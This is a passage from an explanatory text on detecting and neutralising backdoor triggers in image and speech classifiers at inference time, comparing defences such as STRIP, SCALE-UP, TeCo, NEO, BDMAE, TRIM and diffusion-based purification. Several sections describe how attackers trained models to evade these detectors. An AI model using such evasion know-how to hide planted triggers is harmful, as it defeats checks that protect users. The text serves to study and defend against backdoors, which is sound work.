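A single answer rarely reveals a trigger, because a backdoored classifier can label a stickered stop sign "speed limit" as confidently as it labels a real speed-limit sign. A detector with black-box access therefore sends altered copies of the input to the model and checks whether the answers change as they would for a normal input. Laying a half-transparent photograph of another sign over a clean stop sign will often change the model's answer or make it unsure. If the stop sign has the trigger sticker, the answer may stay "speed limit" whatever the overlay, because the sticker alone is enough to produce it.

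Detectors of this kind differ in how they alter the input and in which reaction they treat as a sign of a trigger. A detector misses triggers that react differently.

### Blending the input with other pictures

STRIP handles each input in four steps:

1. It makes N copies of the input and blends each one with a clean picture, drawn at random from a set the defender has kept aside.
2. It sends the copies to the model and collects the probability of every class for each copy.
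3. It computes the entropy of these predictions, a measure in bits of how uncertain they are.
4. It flags the input if the entropy is at or below a threshold.

If the possible answers have shares p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −(p₁·log₂ p₁ + p₂·log₂ p₂ + …)

Suppose N is 4 and the model labels all four copies of a stickered stop sign "speed limit". That answer has a share of 1, and since log₂ 1 = 0, the entropy is 0 bits. If the model labels four copies of a clean sign "stop", "yield", "no entry" and "speed limit", each answer has a share of ¼. Since log₂ ¼ = −2, the entropy is 4 × ¼ × 2 = 2 bits. Three identical answers and one different one give 0.81 bits.

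Counting labels like this simplifies STRIP, which applies the formula to each copy's class probabilities separately and then averages the N results. The score therefore measures the model's confidence on each copy and doesn't check whether the copies get the same label. In principle, if four copies got four different labels, each with probability 1, the score would also be 0 and cause a false alarm.

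To set the threshold, the defender runs clean pictures through the same steps and fits a bell curve to their entropies. The defender then chooses a false rejection rate, also called the false-alarm rate, and puts the threshold at the point on the curve with that share of clean inputs below it. The false acceptance rate is the share of triggered inputs that the threshold lets through.

The main tests in *STRIP* used 100 blended copies of each input. At a preset false rejection rate of 1%, the reported average false acceptance rate was 0.46%. The rate was 0% for four of the five combinations of trigger and dataset, and 1.85% for the small square on handwritten digits. Some of these misses may have been harmless, since most of the triggered pictures that STRIP missed no longer received the attacker's label.

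STRIP relies on the assumption that the trigger produces the same answer on any picture and still works after blending. This assumption does not depend on the trigger's area, so the developers call STRIP insensitive to trigger size. The assumption fails for triggers that work only on certain source classes. The developers planted a trigger that made the model classify pictures from seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes as "horse" 98.2% of the time, but only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. Blending a cat with a ship makes it less clearly a cat, which probably weakens such a trigger. The entropies of triggered inputs still differed from those of clean ones, but a defender would need triggered examples to use the difference. The developers list these triggers as an unsolved problem.

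*SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that STRIP also did about as well as guessing on warps and sample-specific triggers. *IDEA* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested STRIP on agents that operate a phone from screenshots. STRIP caught 93.7% of the triggered steps when a patch in a fixed corner always led to the same click, but at most 16.9% for the other kinds of trigger. One of those made the agent click the patch itself, wherever it appeared, so the click the attacker wanted changed from screen to screen.

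An attacker who prepared for STRIP made the entropies of clean and triggered inputs similar while keeping an attack success rate of 99.95%. However, this also made the entropies of clean inputs unusually high, which could alert the defender.

### When the classifier changes

The error rates in *STRIP* come from a few networks that its developers trained themselves. Liu, Khreishah and colleagues (2022) got similar results on those networks in *An Adaptive Black-box Defense against Trojan Attacks (TROJDEF)* and then tried others. They compared STRIP with their own detector, TrojDef, at a false rejection rate of 1%. The table uses their trigger names.

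| Pictures | Classifier | Trigger | False acceptance, STRIP | False acceptance, TrojDef |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Supplied by STRIP's developers | "face" | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | New network, trained from scratch | "face" | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Larger network, pre-trained on ImageNet | "face" | 100% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Larger network, pre-trained on ImageNet | "bottle" | 24.5% | 19.5% |
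| GTSRB traffic signs | New network, trained from scratch | "face" | 100% | 0% |

STRIP caught every triggered image with one classifier and none with another, even though the images and trigger were the same. Training settings could also matter. On handwritten digits, doubling the batch size (the number of images the network processes between weight updates) from 64 to 128 raised STRIP's false acceptance rate from 0.1% to 17.05%.

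Liu, Khreishah and colleagues suggest that some classifiers are so sensitive to blending that clean and triggered inputs have similar entropies. The way STRIP sets its threshold may also cause it to miss triggered inputs, because the bell curve it fits extends below zero and entropy cannot be negative. If clean inputs had an average entropy of 0.30 bits and a standard deviation of 0.15, a threshold at the curve's 1% point would be about −0.05, and STRIP would never flag anything. STRIP's developers got a negative threshold when they tried a false rejection rate of 0.05% on the digits.

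A negative threshold would also explain a jump in the TrojDef tests. On one CIFAR-10 network with a "star" trigger, STRIP's false acceptance rate was 0% at a false rejection rate of 1%, but 100% at 0.75%. If this is the cause, the defender could avoid some of the failures by dropping the bell curve and setting the threshold at the entropy below which 1% of the clean pictures actually fall.

### Adding random noise

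TrojDef makes many copies of the input and adds random noise to a square of random size and position in each. It then subtracts the share of the second most common label from the share of the most common one. If the model labels six copies of a clean stop sign "stop" three times, "yield" twice and "no entry" once, the difference is 3/6 − 2/6 = 1/6. If it labels all six copies of a stickered sign "speed limit", the difference is 1 − 0 = 1.

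TrojDef uses less noise on brighter pictures, so it multiplies the difference by the strength of the noise. An answer that holds up under strong noise is therefore more suspicious than one that holds up under weak noise. TrojDef then passes the result through an S-shaped function, which spreads out the scores in the range where clean and triggered inputs overlap. It flags the input if the final score is above a threshold set on clean pictures.

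Liu, Khreishah and colleagues prove that the difference is exactly 1 for every triggered input and smaller for every clean one if the model never makes a mistake on either, the noise matches the distribution of the training pixels, and the number of copies is infinite. No real case meets these conditions, so TrojDef's results depend on practical choices, such as adding noise only to the blue channel of a colour picture. On traffic signs with the "face" trigger, this gave a false acceptance rate of 0%, while noise in only the red or only the green channel gave 100%. The blue channel worked in most of their tests, but a defender with no triggered examples couldn't check whether it suits a new model.

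TrojDef assumes that noise disturbs the real content of a picture more than the trigger. This is plausible for a solid patch, which a randomly placed square of noise often misses, but not for a faint overlay that covers the whole picture. With a Hello Kitty overlay at an opacity of 0.1, TrojDef's false acceptance rate was 91.4% on one CIFAR-10 network and 95.75% on another. The overlay was a weaker attack than the patches, with an attack success rate under 70%.

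### Brightening the picture

Guo and colleagues' detector, SCALE-UP, multiplies every pixel value by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 and measures the share of the five brightened images that keep the original label. It flags the input if that share is above a threshold. SCALE-UP needs only hard labels and no clean data, but the share can take just six values, from 0 out of 5 to 5 out of 5.

Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (brightest), and any value that multiplication pushes above 1 is set to 1. A pixel value of 0.2 becomes 0.6 in the first copy and 1 in the second. In the last copy, every value that started above 0.09 is 1, and most of the detail in a stop sign is lost. A black-and-white sticker does not change, because 0 times anything is 0 and the white pixels are already at 1.

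The cap on pixel values can also erase a trigger. A pattern of values between 0.4 and 0.8 becomes a uniform bright area at the first multiplication because every value reaches the cap. *TED++* (2025), which introduces a detector that uses the network's internals, describes the cap as a natural limitation of SCALE-UP.

The black-and-white example does not explain why SCALE-UP is also good at detecting warps. Guo and colleagues' proof that a triggered input keeps its label when its pixel values are multiplied treats the network as a much simpler kind of model. It also assumes nearly as many poisoned training pictures as clean ones, though real attackers usually poison far fewer. The experiments are better evidence, since SCALE-UP still detected successful attacks when only 0.4% of the training pictures were poisoned.

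Pictures from some classes keep their labels under brightening even without a trigger, which causes false alarms. A second version of SCALE-UP corrects for this with 100 clean pictures per class, but this raised the average AUROC on CIFAR-10 only slightly, from 0.928 to 0.933. AUROC is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen triggered input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

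SCALE-UP's AUROC fell to 0.467 when an attacker trained the model to evade it, but a little random noise then stopped the trigger from working on most pictures.

### Comparing kinds of corruption

*Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*, by Liu, Li and colleagues, introduces a detector called TeCo. It is based on the observation that triggers resist some kinds of image corruption much better than others, while clean images tend to lose their labels at a similar rate whatever the corruption. TeCo applies 15 kinds of corruption to the input, such as noise, blur and fog, each at five levels of severity. For each kind, it records the lowest level at which the model's label changes, or 6 if it never does. It flags the input if the standard deviation of these 15 numbers is high.

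With five kinds of corruption and invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

| | Noise | Blur | Fog | Low contrast | Compression | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop sign | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Stop sign with sticker | 6 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 2.4 |

In this example, blur and compression immediately destroy the sticker, so the label goes back to "stop", while the other corruptions leave the sticker working. TeCo relies on the trigger resisting some corruptions better than others. It would miss a trigger that survived every corruption at every level, because every corruption would score 6 and the standard deviation would be 0.

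TeCo's average AUROC was 0.943 across seven attacks, five datasets and four network designs. The table shows its CIFAR-10 results beside SCALE-UP's. Both groups of researchers also tested STRIP, which gives a common reference.

| Trigger | STRIP, tested by Guo and colleagues | SCALE-UP | STRIP, tested by Liu, Li and colleagues | TeCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.989 | 0.971 | 0.790 | 0.911 |
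| Warp | 0.475 | 0.918 | 0.395 | 0.915 |
| Sample-specific | 0.498 | 0.945 | 0.364 | 0.868 |

Both newer detectors catch the warp and the sample-specific trigger, while STRIP does no better than guessing on either. The table doesn't show which newer detector is better, because STRIP's score on the patch differs by 0.2 between the two groups. This suggests that the networks the groups trained differ as much as the detectors do.

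A detector with a high AUROC also needs a well-chosen threshold. TeCo requires no clean data, but a defender without any has to guess the threshold. When Liu, Li and colleagues set it to 1 in every case, about 79% of TeCo's decisions were right on average. With a conventional network on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, TeCo ranked the inputs almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.97, but only 65% of its decisions were right because the threshold was in the wrong place.

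TeCo may also need up to 75 altered copies of each input, while SCALE-UP needs five. *DetectViT* (2026), which introduces a detector that uses the network's internals, reports that a method based on changes such as blurring took up to 4.29 seconds per input.

TeCo's AUROC for a sample-specific trigger on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.87 to 0.59 when the attacker trained the model to evade TeCo, while the attack success rate stayed near 92%. Under the same attack, however, TeCo's AUROC was still 0.91 on two other datasets.

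### Looking for triggers that are too fragile

Some of the strongest recent results for a detector that sees only hard labels come from work on speech. *STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses two opposite signs of a trigger. The trigger may be too robust, so that the label stays the same when it should change, or too fragile, so that the label changes when it should stay the same. For example, a trigger that consists of the echo of a particular room can stop working when the acoustics change, so the label changes even though the speaker has not.

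STEP makes 26 altered copies of each recording. In 15 of them, it mixes in other people's speech at three strengths, which should change the model's label if the recording is clean. The other 11 have mild distortions, such as background noise, a different room or a slight speed change, which should leave a clean recording's label the same. For each group, STEP notes how often the label changed and scores the pattern against what it has learned from clean recordings. It then combines the two scores, giving more weight to the one that varies less on clean recordings. The defender needs some clean recordings but no examples of a trigger.

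Wang and colleagues tested it against seven attacks on a model that identifies speakers. The table shows the AUROC for three of the attacks and the average over all seven.

| Detector | Added tone | Room echo | Emotional tone of voice | Average of seven attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| SCALE-UP | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TeCo | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
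| STEP | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

STRIP works well on the added tone, which behaves like a sticker, and less well on triggers that alter the whole recording. SCALE-UP fails because many speech models first adjust every recording to a standard loudness, which cancels the multiplication. Its AUROC was above 0.98 on a speaker-verification system without this adjustment. TeCo's AUROC scores are far below 0.5, meaning it rated clean recordings as more suspicious than triggered ones. Its corruptions damaged ordinary speech more than the triggers. The assumptions SCALE-UP and TeCo make about triggers in images may therefore not hold in other media.

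When the researchers played triggered recordings through a loudspeaker and re-recorded them on three phones, STEP also caught every one that still fooled the model, although the test had only 180 recordings. The average AUROC fell to about 0.92 when they changed both the type of network and the task.

The attackers in the main tests had poisoned 20% of the training data, far more than many attacks need, so the triggers may have been unusually strong. Even so, when the threshold is set to make the two error rates equal, STEP misses 4.5% of triggered inputs and wrongly flags 4.5% of clean ones on average. In the earlier example of a million inputs, 100 of them triggered, it would miss four or five triggered inputs and raise about 45,000 false alarms.

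## How can a trigger be located and covered?

If a defence can find the trigger sticker on a stop sign and cover it, the model will usually answer "stop" again. With black-box access, the defence has to search by covering parts of the picture and checking whether the answer changes.

Covering part of the real sign can change the model's answer, just as covering a trigger can, so a method that can't distinguish the two will damage clean pictures while it repairs triggered ones.

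### Reading the location from inside the network

A defender with full access to the network can locate the trigger without trial and error. *Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) uses Grad-CAM, which draws a heat map of the parts of a picture that contributed most to the model's answer. Near its output, an image network holds a stack of coarse grids, each responding to a different visual feature. Grad-CAM measures how strongly the score of the chosen class depends on each grid, adds the grids together, weighted by that dependence, and keeps the positive values. When a backdoored model classifies a stop sign with a trigger sticker as a speed limit sign, the map is hottest over the sticker.

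Februus cuts out every part of the picture where the heat exceeds a threshold and paints the hole a neutral colour. A second network, trained on unlabelled clean pictures with grey boxes in random places, then fills the hole with plausible content. Without this filling step, cutting out the region lowered accuracy by as much as 10%.

Doan and colleagues tested patch triggers on four datasets of objects, traffic signs and faces. The attack success rate fell from 100% to at most 0.25%. Accuracy on pictures with the trigger recovered to within 0.4 points of the accuracy of a model without a backdoor on clean pictures. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by less than 2 points.

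Februus did much worse in a later test by Sun and colleagues, who used newer versions of the heat map. Clean accuracy dropped from 91.5% to about 81% on a face-recognition network of the same basic design, and from 95.5% to about 65% on a deeper network. The results depended heavily on the threshold and on which layer supplied the heat map. Doan and colleagues had chosen their threshold with labelled test pictures, which many defenders lack.

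The heat map also has the same ambiguity as a changed answer, because it marks whatever the model relied on, which in a clean photograph is the face itself.

### Covering a spot with a plain block

NEO, the defence by Udeshi and colleagues, replaces the heat map with trial and error. It assumes that the trigger fits inside a small square and always sits at the same place in the picture. For each incoming picture it works as follows:

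1. Sort the pixels into three groups by colour and take the average colour of the largest group.
2. Place a square of that colour at a random position and ask the model for a label. Repeat this 400 times and note every position where the label changes.
3. For each of those positions, copy the pixels that the square covered and paste them at the same place onto clean training pictures. Use pictures of the class that the model named after the covering.
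4. If the pasted pixels change the label of enough clean pictures, accept the position as the trigger's and return the label of the covered picture.

The square's colour matters because a yellow square over a yellow sticker might leave the trigger working. The most common colour in the picture is unlikely to be the sticker's, since the sticker is small. Udeshi and colleagues calculate that about 100 random placements are enough, on average, to cover almost all of a trigger that occupies up to a tenth of the picture.

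Step 3 deals with the ambiguity. Suppose covering one spot changes the model's label from "speed limit" to "stop". NEO pastes the original pixels from that spot onto clean stop signs. If the pixels are the attacker's sticker, the model labels most of those signs "speed limit". If they are part of a real sign, such as a piece of a digit, most of the stop signs keep their label. The defender pastes random pieces of clean pictures onto other clean pictures to measure how often the label changes by accident, then sets the threshold much higher than this rate.

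Udeshi and colleagues tested NEO on three backdoored models, using a stream of 500 pictures for each, 50 of which carried a trigger. The table shows the effect of adding the confirmation step.

| Pictures | Triggered pictures found, before → after confirmation | Clean pictures wrongly flagged, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| American traffic signs | 40 → 38 of 50 | 15 → 8 of 450 |
| Faces | 43 → 43 of 50 | 39 → 0 of 450 |
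| Handwritten digits | 50 → 50 of 50 | 0 → 0 of 450 |

NEO detected 76%, 86% and 100% of the triggered pictures. The confirmation step removed all 39 false alarms on faces without losing any correct detections, but only about half of the false alarms on traffic signs.

Recovered accuracy was good on faces, where it rose from 6.37% to 73.61%, against 74.87% on clean pictures. It was weaker on a set of 547 stop signs, which the model labelled correctly 92.14% of the time when they had no trigger:

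| Trigger on the stop signs | Accuracy without NEO | Accuracy with NEO |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow square | 5.48% | 74.22% |
| Flower | 1.83% | 80.99% |
| Bomb | 2.93% | 76.05% |

With the yellow square, the model recognised 98 fewer signs after the covering than it did on clean pictures. It still labelled 51 more signs "speed limit" than it did on clean pictures, so some triggers remained active. The sticker had also raised the number of signs with no prediction from 6 to 52, and the covering did not reduce it.

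The choice of clean pictures in step 3 also determines which triggers NEO can confirm. Udeshi and colleagues first pasted the covered pixels onto pictures from every class and missed triggers that work only on certain source classes, a kind that also defeats STRIP. When they pasted only onto pictures from the class the model predicted after the covering, NEO detected 91% of such triggers on CIFAR-10 and all of them on handwritten digits.

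NEO also gives the defender a copy of the trigger, because the covered pixels contain it. The defender can then paste it onto other pictures to test the model.

The search is slow, taking roughly 80 to 130 seconds per picture. In one run on 500 traffic signs, the first triggered picture came a tenth of the way through, and the run took 6,863 seconds, or nearly two hours. When it came 80% of the way through, the run took more than nine hours. Once NEO knows the trigger's position, it only has to cover that one place, which is fast.

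Udeshi and colleagues argue that the search would be short in practice, because an attacker would want to use the backdoor soon. But on a clean model NEO never finds a trigger, so it repeats the full search on every picture for as long as the service runs. After NEO finds a trigger, it checks only the remembered position, so a sticker on a different part of a later sign would get through.

### Hiding three-quarters of the picture

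A single block works poorly on a large photograph because there are too many possible positions, sizes and shapes to try. Sun and colleagues add that a block covering half of an irregular trigger may leave enough of the trigger visible for it to work. Their defence, BDMAE, hides most of the picture and uses a masked autoencoder, a publicly available network trained to reconstruct pictures from a small part of each.

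BDMAE divides the picture into a 14×14 grid of 196 squares and hides 147 of them (75%) at random. The autoencoder restores the hidden squares from the remaining 49. The main object usually stays recognisable, but a hidden sticker rarely comes back because nothing around it suggests it was there. BDMAE makes 25 restorations, in five rounds of five, and uses them to give each square two scores.

The image score measures how much the restoration differs from the original. In each round, BDMAE builds a full image from only restored squares and compares it with the input using a standard measure of structural similarity. A square with a sticker on it should differ clearly from its restoration. The label score is the share of the 25 copies in which the mask hid the square and the model's answer changed.

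The label score alone separates a trigger from its surroundings poorly. Suppose a sticker fits inside one square and the answer changes whenever the mask hides that square. A mask hides each square three times out of four, so the sticker's square scores about 0.75. A harmless square's score rises only when a mask hides both it and the sticker, which happens about 56% of the time. With only 25 masks and 195 harmless squares, some harmless squares will score nearly as high as the sticker's.

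BDMAE therefore refines each score in ten further steps. In each step, it picks half of the highest-scoring squares to hide, partly at random but favouring neighbours of squares it has already picked, because most triggers are connected shapes. It then restores the hidden squares and queries the model. If the answer changes, every hidden square gains 0.05 and every other suspicious square loses 0.05. If the answer stays the same, the hidden squares lose 0.05 and the others gain 0.05. Over the ten steps, this raises the scores of squares that control the answer and lowers the rest.

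BDMAE then averages the two scores and restores only the squares whose average exceeds a threshold. No single threshold suits every dataset, so it uses five, from 0.4 to 0.6, and merges the results. It raises the thresholds if more than a quarter of the squares would exceed them.

Sun and colleagues tested small patches and icons as triggers. Without a defence, the model correctly labelled fewer than 10% of triggered pictures on every dataset. The table shows the results with the larger of two public autoencoders.

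| Pictures | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy with BDMAE | Recovered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3% | 92.7% | 91.1% |
| GTSRB traffic signs | 98.5% | 98.4% | 96.0% |
| Faces of 170 people | 95.5% | 92.9% | 91.8% |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | 89.5% | 83.9% | 83.7% |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | 84.0% | 72.6% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 82.3% | 69.5% | 73.9% |

On the last two datasets, BDMAE does better on triggered pictures than on clean ones, probably because a sticker gives the scores a definite place to concentrate. In a clean picture, restoration can lose the fine detail that separates two similar classes. The model's answer then changes without any trigger, and BDMAE replaces real content. This would also explain why BDMAE lowered a clean model's accuracy so much on 100 ImageNet classes.

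Sample-specific triggers are harder for BDMAE. Sun and colleagues tested an attack that draws different coloured curves or shapes on each picture, often in several fragments. On CIFAR-10, BDMAE reduced the attack's ASR from 98.4% to between 10% and 13%, with a recovered accuracy of 80% to 82%. On traffic signs, the ASR was still 21% with the smaller autoencoder and 27% with the larger one.

BDMAE can leave harmless marks in an image and still succeed, because the label score rises only for marks that affect the answer. In one example, a picture of a dog had a red line and a blue line drawn on it. BDMAE removed only the red one, and the model recognised the dog.

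The cost is about 50 restorations per picture, in addition to the 46 extra queries.

### Removing one object at a time

TRIM, the defence in *Beyond Small Patches*, works with the shapes in a picture rather than with grid squares, which cut across stickers, faces and letters. Segment Anything, a public model, outlines every object, part and patch of texture that it can separate from its surroundings. TRIM discards tiny outlines, merges those that overlap heavily, and skips any region larger than a quarter of the picture. It fills each remaining region in turn with plausible content and runs the defended model on the result. If the label changes, TRIM marks the region as suspicious. Finally, it combines all the suspicious regions and fills them together in the original picture.

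In one example, a yellow square in a photograph of a desk with a cassette player makes the model answer "tench", a kind of fish. TRIM removed the player's door, a red object, a black box, a computer mouse, a sheet of paper and the base of a monitor, one at a time, and the answer stayed "tench". When TRIM removed the yellow square, the answer became "cassette player".

When a region closely resembles one stored from an earlier picture, TRIM reuses the earlier result and saves a query. The table shows how TRIM performed against several kinds of trigger.

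| Trigger | Pictures | ASR, no defence | ASR with TRIM | Clean accuracy, no defence → with TRIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five attacks | CIFAR-10 | 97.94% | 3.77% | 91.89% → 85.83% |
| Average of five attacks | ImageNet, 10 classes | 78.45% | 5.06% | 81.58% → 76.81% |
| Two separate triggers | CIFAR-10 | 91.56% | 3.45% | 89.73% → 84.13% |
| Scattered pieces | CIFAR-10 | 88.21% | 2.03% | 86.45% → 84.56% |
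| Sample-specific | CIFAR-10 | 98.12% | 16.34% | 90.56% → 86.03% |

The ImageNet average includes an attack that hardly worked even before any defence, with an ASR of only 10.46%. For the other four attacks, TRIM cut the average ASR from about 95% to about 5%. Most of the results in *Beyond Small Patches* are ASR and clean accuracy, which show that the attacker's label mostly disappeared but give less information about how often the true label came back.

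TRIM, like BDMAE, is weakest against sample-specific triggers. These triggers change from image to image, so they rarely resemble a stored one. According to *Beyond Small Patches*, they are also harder to isolate as a single region.

TRIM can miss both triggers when a picture contains two. Suppose a stop sign has two stickers and either one is enough to produce "speed limit". When TRIM fills one, the other keeps the label at "speed limit", so TRIM marks neither region. NEO would have the same problem because it covers one place at a time. BDMAE should be less affected, since a mask that hides three-quarters of the picture hides two given squares together more than half the time.

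*Beyond Small Patches* acknowledges this limit, although TRIM did well in the test with two triggers. The paper suggests that one trigger usually dominates, so TRIM finds and stores that one first, which makes the weaker one easier to find in later pictures. However, the paper describes the last step inconsistently. In the main text, TRIM fills all suspicious regions together, while in an appendix it removes only the first trigger found in each picture, to save time. The second version could leave another working trigger in the picture.

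TRIM's speed depends mostly on how it fills the regions. An ImageNet photograph has about 50 regions to test. Filling them one at a time with Stable Diffusion, at nearly six seconds each, would take about five minutes. *Beyond Small Patches* reports about 7 seconds of filling per photograph, so TRIM presumably processes many regions together or reuses many stored verdicts. With the simple inpainting algorithm, which spreads the surrounding colours inwards, filling 50 regions and querying the model about each would take roughly 3 seconds. CIFAR-10 pictures have about four regions, so they take far less time.

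### When the covered region is the object itself

TRIM guards against mistaking the object for a trigger mainly by ignoring large regions. This works when the object fills much of the picture, but less well when a small detail decides the class. For example, two speed-limit signs can differ in a single digit that covers a few per cent of the picture, and filling that digit may well change the label.

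The results on GTSRB, whose classes include several speed limits, fit this explanation. In one test, TRIM lowered clean accuracy on GTSRB from 96.98% to 87.78%. On handwritten digits, where the digit is the main object in the picture, TRIM lowered clean accuracy only from 97.54% to 97.13% under the same attack.

Clean accuracy is also sensitive to TRIM's settings. *Beyond Small Patches* varied them on a set of ImageNet photographs that the model classified with 79.11% accuracy without a defence:

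| Setting | Value | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of candidate regions that TRIM may purify | 0.15 | 78.5% | 3.6% |
| | 0.35 | 62.0% | 9.3% |
| | 0.50 | 38.2% | 12.1% |
| Similarity needed to reuse a stored verdict | 0.95 | 73.1% | 6.4% |
| | 0.90 | 62.0% | 9.3% |
| | 0.80 | 24.9% | 11.8% |

Allowing TRIM to purify more regions damaged clean pictures without stopping more attacks. The similarity rule probably matters because stored mistakes spread. If TRIM marks a harmless region as a trigger, it will fill similar regions in later pictures without querying the model again, and a looser rule makes more regions count as similar. A defender can't easily tune either setting without labelled pictures, which TRIM is supposed to make unnecessary.

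NEO addresses this ambiguity more directly by pasting the covered pixels onto other pictures. A trigger should change the label of almost any picture, while a digit from one sign should rarely do so. The test needs a supply of clean, labelled pictures and some extra queries.

*BDFirewall* avoids the ambiguity because it does not use the model's answers. A trained network first marks the parts of a picture that seem clean and treats the rest as a patch. Its training data are clean pictures with artificial patches of random shape, pattern and position pasted on. Because the patches are much smaller than the clean area, a network could score well by marking everything as clean, so the training includes a term that rewards overlap between the predicted and true areas. Early versions often drew incomplete masks, especially around the edges of the patch, and the developers added connections inside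 the network to sharpen them. A second network then fills in the patch area.

The trigger has to be located and covered before the whole image is processed, because that processing would reduce the contrast between a patch and its surroundings, which the method depends on. The method should leave a real speed-limit digit uncovered, since the digit belongs on the sign. But it may also miss a trigger that looks as if it belongs, such as sunglasses on a face.

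## Can an input be cleaned without locating the trigger?

A warp or a faint overlay changes the whole picture, so there is no single region to cover. When Yu and colleagues tested BDMAE, which looks for small triggers, against a faint cartoon overlay on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was still 97%. A defender can instead process the whole picture in a way that damages the trigger more than the object. This does not require knowing where the trigger is, and it often needs no extra queries.

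### Blurring and shrinking

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. Sun and colleagues tried a weak and a strong blur, both averaging over a 3×3 square. A lone bright pixel on a black background keeps about 62% of its brightness under the weak blur and about 20% under the strong one. The table shows how blurring affected a CIFAR-10 backdoor whose trigger was a single coloured pixel.

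| | Clean accuracy | Recovered accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93.7% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Weak blur | 92.0% | 0.5% | 99.4% |
| Strong blur | 65.6% | 65.0% | 3.5% |

The weak blur left the trigger working. The strong blur disabled it, but the model then misread a third of the clean pictures.

Shrink-and-pad makes the picture smaller and places it at a random position on a blank background of the original size. The trigger ends up smaller and in a different place from where the network learned it, but so does the object. Sun and colleagues tested weak and strong versions of both methods on patches and small icons:

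| Pictures | Defence | Clean accuracy, weak → strong | ASR, weak → strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Shrink-and-pad | 90.7% → 86.7% | 45.0% → 57.9% |
| Faces | Blur | 95.5% → 95.2% | 100% → 89.4% |
| Faces | Shrink-and-pad | 93.8% → 88.3% | 62.5% → 38.3% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | Blur | 81.2% → 76.0% | 96.1% → 33.1% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | Shrink-and-pad | 80.0% → 77.2% | 46.0% → 22.5% |

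None of these settings is good enough to rely on, and on CIFAR-10 the stronger version of shrink-and-pad let more attacks through. But simple methods sometimes work well. On the GTSRB traffic signs, strong blur had 97.7% clean accuracy and 94.9% recovered accuracy, close to BDMAE's 98.4% and 96.0%, probably because signs have bold shapes that survive blurring. Against a faint patch of noise on ten ImageNet classes, weak shrink-and-pad had 83.3% recovered accuracy, compared with at best 73.1% for BDMAE. A defender without labelled pictures can't tell in advance which case applies.

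The result also depends on the network's training. In Yu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, shrink-and-pad cut clean accuracy from 88.4% to 58.0% on a network with an ordinary patch backdoor. On a network whose attacker had included physical transformations in the training to make the trigger more robust, clean accuracy stayed at 91.5%, but the ASR was still 91.1%. That training presumably taught the network to recognise both objects and triggers after they had been moved or resized.

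### Adding noise and restoring the picture

A strong transformation would do less harm if the defender could restore the lost detail, and diffusion models, a kind of image generator, are good at this. Developers train one by adding random noise to pictures in many small steps until only noise is left, and the network learns to estimate the noise at each step. The model generates a new picture by starting from pure noise and repeatedly removing the noise it estimates. To clean an existing picture, the defender adds only part of the noise and lets the model remove it.

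After some number of steps, the noisy picture x' is

x' = √a·x + √(1 − a)·z

where x is the original picture, z is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a falls from 1 towards 0 as the steps add up. Suppose a trigger pixel has brightness 1 and the pixel it replaced had brightness 0.2. At a = 0.25, the first becomes 0.5 plus noise and the second 0.1 plus noise. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.87, so the gap of 0.4 is hard to see in a single pixel. The model fills in what it has learned to expect in ordinary pictures, and they don't contain the trigger. However, the same noise can hide a digit on a speed-limit sign, and the model may then restore the wrong one.

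*SampDetox* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) proves that clean and triggered pictures become statistically harder to tell apart with each step of noise. The theorem supports the idea that enough noise removes any trigger, but it doesn't show that the picture's true content survives.

An early method of this kind, DiffPure, was a poor defence against patches. It was designed for adversarial perturbations, tiny changes that fool a model without any backdoor. When Sun and colleagues ran it on 500 pictures from CIFAR-10, about 16% of attacks still succeeded, compared with less than 1% with BDMAE. It also altered facial features and expressions in portraits, which matters a lot in face recognition, and it sometimes left the trigger visible on traffic signs without restoring the digits.

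ZIP, the defence in Shi, Du and colleagues (2023), *Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification*, instead breaks up the trigger with a simple transformation, such as a blur. A pre-trained diffusion model then generates a sharp picture, guided by the blurred one. Many sharp pictures would look the same after blurring, but the diffusion model tends to generate one without a trigger because it was trained on ordinary pictures. ZIP needs no clean examples or task-specific training, and it queries the deployed model only once, to classify the purified picture.

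ZIP's restoration is imperfect. In Yu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, it cut the average ASR of five attacks from 99.9% to 2.7%, but clean accuracy fell from 89.4% to 75.7%. In *BDFirewall*, ZIP worked far better against triggers that slightly change the whole picture than against a solid patch, with an ASR after ZIP of 1.4% for a faint sample-specific trigger and 81.1% for the patch. These results contradict Yang and colleagues' claim that ZIP and similar purifiers handle only small triggers in specific regions.

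### More noise where the picture changed

SampDetox, the defence by Yang and colleagues, uses different amounts of noise in different parts of the picture. They first applied ten attacks to 200 CIFAR-10 pictures each and measured two things. One was how visible the trigger was:

v = (1 − SSIM) / 2

SSIM measures the structural similarity of two pictures, here the clean and the triggered version, and equals 1 when they are identical. A trigger's robustness is the share of noise that must be mixed into the picture before the model stops giving the attacker's label. Triggers with a visibility below 0.13 all had a robustness below 0.18. The triggers that withstood more noise were also more visible, which should make them easier to find.

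SampDetox therefore cleans a picture in two stages:

1. It adds weak noise to the whole picture and removes it with a diffusion model. This should destroy the faint triggers.
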